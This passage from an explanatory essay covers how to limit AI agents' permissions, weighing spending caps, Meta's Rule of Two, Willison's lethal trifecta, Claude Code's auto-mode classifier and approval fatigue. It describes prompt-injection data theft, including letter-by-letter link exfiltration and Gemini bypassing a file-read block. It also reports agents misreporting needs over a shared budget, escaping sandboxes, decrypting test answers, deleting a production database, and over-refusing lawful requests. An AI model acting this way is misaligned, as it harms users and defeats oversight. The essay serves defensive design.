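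Total spending can also understate the harm. If each of the thousand agents spends $500 on the same scarce medicine, together they might empty every pharmacy in a city, even though no single purchase would matter much. To prevent this, somebody at the company would have to think in advance to set a shared cap on that medicine.

A shared allowance also gives agents something to compete for. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studied pairs of agents that shared one resource. Enforcing each agent's permissions prevented the harm that came from exceeding them, but an agent could still harm the other by misreporting its state. In a company with a shared budget, for example, an agent might exaggerate how urgently it needed the remaining money. The paper calls such misreporting the most important open problem its experiments revealed. Because each test had only two agents, the paper could not study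 alliances against a third agent or harm that arises through a chain of permitted actions by many agents.

Neither tests nor human reviewers are well suited to finding harms that build up. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which measures how well agents keep to what their users have authorised, ends each run after five minutes or 35 turns and acknowledges that it may miss failures that take days to develop. In a live system, the number of actions and messages to oversee grows with the number of agents, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out. If 1,000 agents each take 20 actions a day, a person who checks one action a minute for eight hours a day will see 2.4% of them and could easily miss a pattern spread thinly across all the agents.

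### Permissions that are dangerous together

As the shop's customer database illustrates, the harm an agent can do with one permission depends on its others. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

1. The agent has access to private data.
2. It reads text that an attacker could have written.
3. It can send information to the outside.

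A language model receives its owner's instructions and the text it is reading as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably tell which instructions to obey. An attacker could email someone's assistant and ask it to forward password-reset messages and then delete them. The assistant may have permission for every step. A single tool can be enough to create this danger. Willison points to a GitHub connector that could read text written by attackers, access private data and send that data out.

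His remedy is to remove one of the three abilities. The third is usually the easiest to give up, since an agent that can't read private data or outside text is much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison welcomed in June 2026 (*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). The mode restricts outgoing requests with fixed rules that do not rely on a model's judgement. Planted text can still distort an answer, but it should no longer be able to make ChatGPT send the user's data to an attacker.

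It is difficult to block every route by which an agent could leak data. Claude's chat service would open a web address only if the user had typed it, the search tool had returned it, or it appeared on a page the service had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and instructed Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. Each visit revealed one letter, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the page-fetching tool from following links on the pages it fetches. A cap on visits would have been a weak substitute, because spelling out an eight-letter name takes only eight visits.

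Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more than stolen data. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises the agent, the rule allows it at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What the user gives up |
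|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only messages from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It works in a test environment | Help with the real inbox |
| Changes and external communication | It writes only to trusted people, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

The shop's agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders and sends refunds, so it has all three properties and would need supervision under Meta's rule. But human supervision may add little. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of those requests and missed about one in nine.

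The rule also counts properties within a single session, but many agents keep notes between sessions. An agent could read a hostile web page on Monday and save its instructions as a note. On Tuesday it might load the note in a session with access to private data and email but no outside text. Each session would appear to satisfy the rule. Anthropic expects this kind of memory poisoning to become more important as agents retain more information. An owner can reduce the danger by treating any note the agent writes after reading outside text as outside text.

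An agent with only two of the properties restricted by Meta's Rule of Two can still cause a disaster. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could access and change a sensitive system, a combination the rule permits, and it apparently acted without any planted instructions. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as an addition to least privilege.

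### Whether these rules are value-free

Rules about combinations work without ranking outcomes from good to bad, but they depend on labels that people choose. Software can often check whether outsiders can write to a source or whether a tool can send data out, but whether data are private or a system is sensitive depends on who would be hurt by their misuse.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised Meta's rule but objected to a diagram that marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without the second property should be unable to affect any "systems that matter" for its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's answer preserves the rule by making the definition of a sensitive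 system depend on a value judgement. It also defines what matters in terms of the user's security, so an owner might overlook a system that matters only to a stranger.

An owner could avoid these judgements by treating all data as private and every system as sensitive. Almost any useful agent that read outside text would then need supervision. Shah described the same trade-off between objectivity and usefulness for impact measures.

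Longer lists of forbidden combinations need more judgement. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* derives them from a company's written policy, so they are only as sensible as that policy. The lists can also become very long, since 40 tools make 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible sets of three. Muruaga needed rules on sequences longer than a pair to catch data theft that no rule on pairs would block.

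Once people have written the list, software can apply it mechanically. Suppose an agent in Muruaga's system delegates work to a sub-agent. If $P$ stands for what each may do and $X$ for the combinations each must avoid, the software calculates

$$P_{\text{sub-agent}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{role}} \qquad X_{\text{sub-agent}} = X_{\text{agent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

where "role" refers to the limits set for the sub-agent's own job. The permissions can only shrink, as with any derived credential, but the prohibitions add up, so delegation cannot remove one.

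These prohibitions don't stop a destructive act that needs only one permitted step. To catch such acts, Muruaga's system compares each request with a task the user declared at the start. In simulated attacks, this reduced the success rate of destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. An attack that resembles the declared task can still get through.

Some dangerous combinations of permissions involve no forbidden action. An assistant that may read a person's calendar, location, messages and contacts could work out that she is seeing a doctor or looking for another job, even though that information appears in none of the four. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that uses an agent's original task to limit what it may infer. They suggest tracking where information came from, limiting the number of queries, and requiring approval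 for sensitive conclusions. The last requires someone to decide which conclusions are sensitive.

Instead of restricting combinations of abilities, developers can try to make models resist planted instructions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences in 2025 and got past most of them in over 90% of attempts. But in July 2026 a company commissioned by Anthropic made 720 attempts against recent Claude models in 72 scenarios, and none succeeded. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that the same protection would stop an agent from installing a malicious program that seemed necessary for its task. If the results hold up, attackers will control agents less often, but an agent with all three abilities could still leak data by mistake.

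### More capable models with the same access

An owner who gives a new model the same permissions as its predecessor may still face a larger possible loss. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance that an agent fails, while the damage a failure could do has grown with the models' abilities and access. If the chance of a serious failure falls from 1% to 0.1% but the possible damage rises from £10,000 to £1 million, the expected loss rises from £100 to £1,000.

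In April 2026, Anthropic applied this reasoning to its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, and judged its blast radius too high for release. It expected to release models of similar ability more widely once defenders had strengthened critical systems and safeguards had improved. The possible damage therefore depends on the rest of the world as well as on the model, so an owner can't determine it from a list of permissions.

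This seems to conflict with the £2,000 cap on the shop's refunds, which gives the same bound for any model, but the two cases differ in what one unit of the permission can do.

| Permission | With a less capable model | With a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 of refunds a day | At most £2,000 lost | At most £2,000 lost |
| 500 emails a day | Clumsy messages that few people believe | Convincing messages written for each recipient |
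| Reading a company's source code | Summaries with mistakes | Discovery of a serious security flaw |
| Running programs in a sandbox | Failed commands | A way out through a permitted service |

Unlike the value of a pound, the harm an agent can do with other permissions depends on its skill, so a true worst case would have to allow for the most skilled agent possible. Owners usually estimate the worst case from what they have seen agents do, so a better model can make that estimate too low.

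More capable models also find routes that nobody thought to limit. Anthropic writes that its models make fewer obvious errors as they improve, but are better at getting around restrictions nobody wrote down. Some have left a sandbox to complete a task, and one recognised the test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Willison describes a similar case from November 2025 in Google's coding tool Antigravity. Text planted on a web page told Gemini to collect secret keys from a file that its file-reading tools were not allowed to open. When those tools refused, Gemini read the file with a general command. The restriction covered only some of the ways to read the file, and a model that gave up after the first refusal would not have exposed the gap.

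An owner should therefore review the caps before switching to a new model, checking again what each permitted action could do and whether the new model can reach money, data or credentials by a route that the limits do not cover. The owner can test this without risking a real loss by running the new model in a copy of the system with worthless data. The caps should also be reviewed when the software around the model changes, because *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* could measure only the combined system, not the contribution of each part. Anthropic adds that the supplier of a remote tool can change what the tool does after the owner has approved it.

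A shop that rents its model may not notice when the model changes unless it fixes the version it uses and switches only after a review. Even a careful review can miss a route that the model finds a month later. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts that are separate from the live system and have strict spending limits. The agent can then get much better at finding and using those credentials without gaining access to anything the owner can't risk losing.

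## Why limits are loosened in use

An owner who reviews a cap can lower or raise it, but most complaints are about caps that are too low. When the shop's £50 ceiling blocks a £400 refund for a broken fridge, the customer complains and an employee has to pay the refund by hand. But nobody may ever learn how much money the ceiling saved by stopping a fraud. As a result, owners tend to raise limits over time.

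### What tight limits cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much tight limits hinder coding agents by running twelve of them on 89 tasks under three sets of rules. Under the loosest, an agent had administrator rights, an open network connection and write access to every file. The middle set removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also restricted network access to a list of addresses and file changes to a small workspace. Nobody told the agents about the rules, so they discovered a limit only when a command failed.

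Every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest rules. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points and its cost rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution.

Much of the loss came from removing administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when those rights were removed, and only slightly further, to 53.9%, when network and file limits were added. Grok 4.5 lost nine percentage points without administrator rights and no more with the added limits, although those limits raised its cost by another half.

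Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because the rules forbade something they required. These tasks could account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss, which a better agent could not recover. Some of the measured loss also came from faulty marking. On one task, the original marking program gave every attempt under the strict rules a zero, but a corrected version passed 80.6% of them.

Someone also has to write the rules, and Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people without a software background could. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action, another left the decisions to a model, and the third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: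 spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but users did not reliably save time overall because setting the rules took time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They blocked 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group that decided every case. "Ask" was often a reasonable choice because three of the categories included both wanted and unwanted actions. For example, a "never" rule on spending would have blocked purchases the user had requested.

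Isolation can also hinder a company's own security staff. Anthropic found that the virtual machine around Cowork prevented customers' monitoring software from tracking what the agent did inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these do not replace live monitoring.

### False denials

The false denial rate is the share of an agent's authorised requests that a system refuses. Surapani and colleagues write that studies almost always omit this figure, although a system that refuses everything would score perfectly on attacks prevented.

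Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, designed a test that such a system would fail. Each scenario keeps the requested action the same and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund may be allowed while a manager's delegation of authority is active, but not after the manager revokes it. Half of the 160 test cases are lawful, so a reviewer that refuses everything gets those wrong.

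Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, prevented all 80 forbidden actions with each of two methods for producing its answers, but it allowed 71 of the 80 lawful actions with one method and only ten with the other. The second method often produced answers that the software could not read, and the software blocked the action whenever this happened. This accounted for 58 of the 80 forbidden actions prevented with that method. The two methods would have scored equally in an evaluation that counted only prevented attacks.

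Adding a second reviewer can block many legitimate requests while preventing few wrong approvals. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access rules, a larger model wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. When Jing and colleagues added a second model that also had to approve each request, it eliminated the wrong approval but blocked 171 of the 767 lawful requests. At that rate, a shop with 40 legitimate refunds a day would wrongly refuse about nine of them.

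The shop might accept nine false denials a day to prevent the loss of a customer database, but not to prevent a £30 mistake, so it needs to know both the number of false denials and the size of the loss. False denials can also weaken security, because frustrated users may switch off the check or grant wider permissions.

*APort Vault* (2026), an evaluation of payment controls for agents, reports that the policy refused all 9,385 requested transfers at one level of the test. Every request came from an attack, so the paper gives no estimate of how often the policy would block a legitimate payment.

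### How access widens

Suppose a shop's agent can read orders but not change them, so it fails when a customer asks it to correct an address. A developer gives the agent write access to the whole order database, which is quicker than creating a permission for addresses alone. The agent corrects the address, and nobody narrows its access afterwards because unused access causes no errors.

Microsoft's security advice describes the same pattern. A team gives an agent a read-only role, then wants it to fix the problems it finds and grants more access than the fixes require. Teams also grant administrator roles to get a trial project working and never revisit them. Temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent.

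AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* calls it a common mistake to expand an agent's permissions after an access error without investigating the cause, and warns of "reactive grants that are never revoked". The error may mean that the owner forgot a permission, or that the agent is attempting something it should not do. Granting the access stops the error in both cases, so the owner loses a possible warning about the agent's behavior.

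AWS recommends setting a ceiling on permissions that still applies if someone changes the agent's own policy, and reviewing unused access every quarter. Its software can also propose a narrower policy based on logs of what the agent has used, though this may differ from what it needs. An agent that unnecessarily chose powerful tools, as many did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, would appear to need them. Logs from June would miss a permission that the agent needs only for the year-end accounts.

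Expiry is more dependable than a review because access ends unless somebody acts to keep it. AWS suggests credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. Short lifetimes help only if the software limits each new credential to the current task, since automatically renewing a broad one would preserve the excess access.

Individual users also widen access to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. The figures were 5% for rules that allow any command and 43% for rules that allow a general-purpose program such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

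### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also gives the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. According to Anthropic, the rate had reached 97% by August 2026.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than requests, but they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

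Anthropic's study of paid testers is better evidence, because every request it counted was known to be dangerous. Testers refused about 17% of these requests early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain the decline, but not the low refusal rate near the start. Testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own projects.

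Yan's participants were more careful. Judging from the published figures, those who decided each case blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the automated reviewer did. They answered only 18 prompts, written in plain language. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't show how much the number of prompts matters, but both are consistent with the idea that people should be asked rarely and clearly. Progent, which needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates, comes closer to this than a system that asks about every command.

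### Sandboxes, automated approval and skipping prompts

Anthropic compares three ways to avoid constant prompts:

| Method | What can stop a harmful action | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Fixed limits on files and network access | Each new capability needs configuring |
| Automated approval | A second model's judgement | The model sometimes approves harmful actions |
| Skipping prompts | Any fixed limits that remain | Nobody reviews the agent's actions |

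Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% within Anthropic, but the isolation weakens when an agent needs wider network access. Skipping permission prompts requires no upkeep, but it is safe only if other limits already keep the damage an agent could do to an acceptable level.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second language model (the classifier) decides whether to block the agent's actions. File reads and edits inside the project skip this review, but most commands and web requests need the classifier's approval. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

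The classifier works in two stages. A quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the quick one flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, from 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
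| Data thefts missed, from 1,000 simulated attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 harmless actions, the quick check alone would block about 17 and the full system about one, but the full system misses roughly three times as many harmful actions. Its 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For instance, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct such errors by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

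In later tests on simulated attacks supplied by Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to auto mode alone.

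These results make a reasonable case for replacing an inattentive person with a classifier, but a classifier is not equivalent to a cap. If each harmful action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, four attempts would give a 53% chance of at least one success. A properly enforced £50 ceiling on refunds blocks every £60 request, however many times the agent tries. Automated approval also isn't value-free, because the classifier has to judge what the user wanted.

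Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". An owner can combine it with a sandbox and with rules that forbid particular actions. Those rules apply in every mode, even when the user skips permission prompts. Auto mode also ignores standing approvals broad enough to let commands bypass the classifier.

### The drift of accepted access

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That access is now routine. Anthropic cites the falling chance of failure, its developers' higher productivity, and the growing loss from not using agents as they do more of the work of people and teams.

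Loosening a limit to raise productivity may be sensible, but higher productivity does not reduce the worst-case harm. Unlike an impact penalty, a cap still holds when the agent has more to gain, but the company that sets the cap can raise it whenever the expected gain seems large enough.

Automated approval became standard in Claude Code within months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on 24 March as a research preview for one business plan, and it was off by default in the desktop app. It became generally available on 10 July and the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August. By late 2026, terminal sessions started in it by default on every plan, except in organisations with a special configuration for US health privacy law.

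Anthropic tested auto mode before making it the default, and the change may have improved safety for people who approved almost everything. The company also had a commercial reason to promote it. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, although those users may already have been more productive.

Small increases are easy to approve because people tend to compare each new limit with the current one. If the shop raised its £2,000 cap by 10% every month, the cap would exceed £6,200 after a year. The shop could guard against this by recording, when it first sets the cap, the largest loss it can afford, and comparing each proposed new cap with that figure.

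### Who sets and checks the limits

Developers who lose time to a tight limit can often loosen it themselves. Surapani and colleagues add that the companies providing tools have to pay for detailed checks, while much of the benefit goes to others. They also expect developers to bypass controls that are harder to use than the unofficial route. Rules from outside the company could counter these incentives, but most current guidance on agents is voluntary.

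OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gives the most direct advice on access. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP attributes this weakness to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. It recommends giving an agent only the tools and functions it needs, and its example of excessive autonomy is software that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. Unlike limits on tools and permissions, confirmation depends on a person's attention.

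The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated more on identity and records. According to Surapani and colleagues, its cybersecurity centre notes in a concept paper that companies' existing audit systems were not designed for agents that delegate work to one another, and calls for logs that the agents cannot alter. Singapore's government framework for agents similarly calls for people to be able to trace and audit what an agent did. Such records help establish who authorised a harmful action, but they don't limit the harm. Surapani and colleagues class both documents as soft law, which sets expectations without legal force.

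The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties cover only the systems it classifies as high-risk. Once those duties apply, providers will have to manage these systems' risks, record events automatically and make it possible for people to intervene. An agent that screens job applicants might count as high-risk, while the shop's refund agent probably would not. The Act specifies outcomes such as traceability and human oversight but leaves the technical means to the provider, so it does not specifically require a spending cap or a scoped credential.

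The market access rule for US brokers requires an annual review and automatic limits that customers cannot loosen. Knight Capital passed its review before its loss, so a similar review of agents' limits would need to include attempts to exceed them.

A company can adopt part of this arrangement without waiting for a law, by requiring someone who does not depend on the agent's output to approve any increase in its limits. Software can support that separation. In Claude Code, an administrator can set the starting mode for a whole organisation and disable auto mode. A project's settings file cannot turn auto mode on, so a project downloaded from a stranger cannot use it to stop Claude Code from asking the developer for approval.
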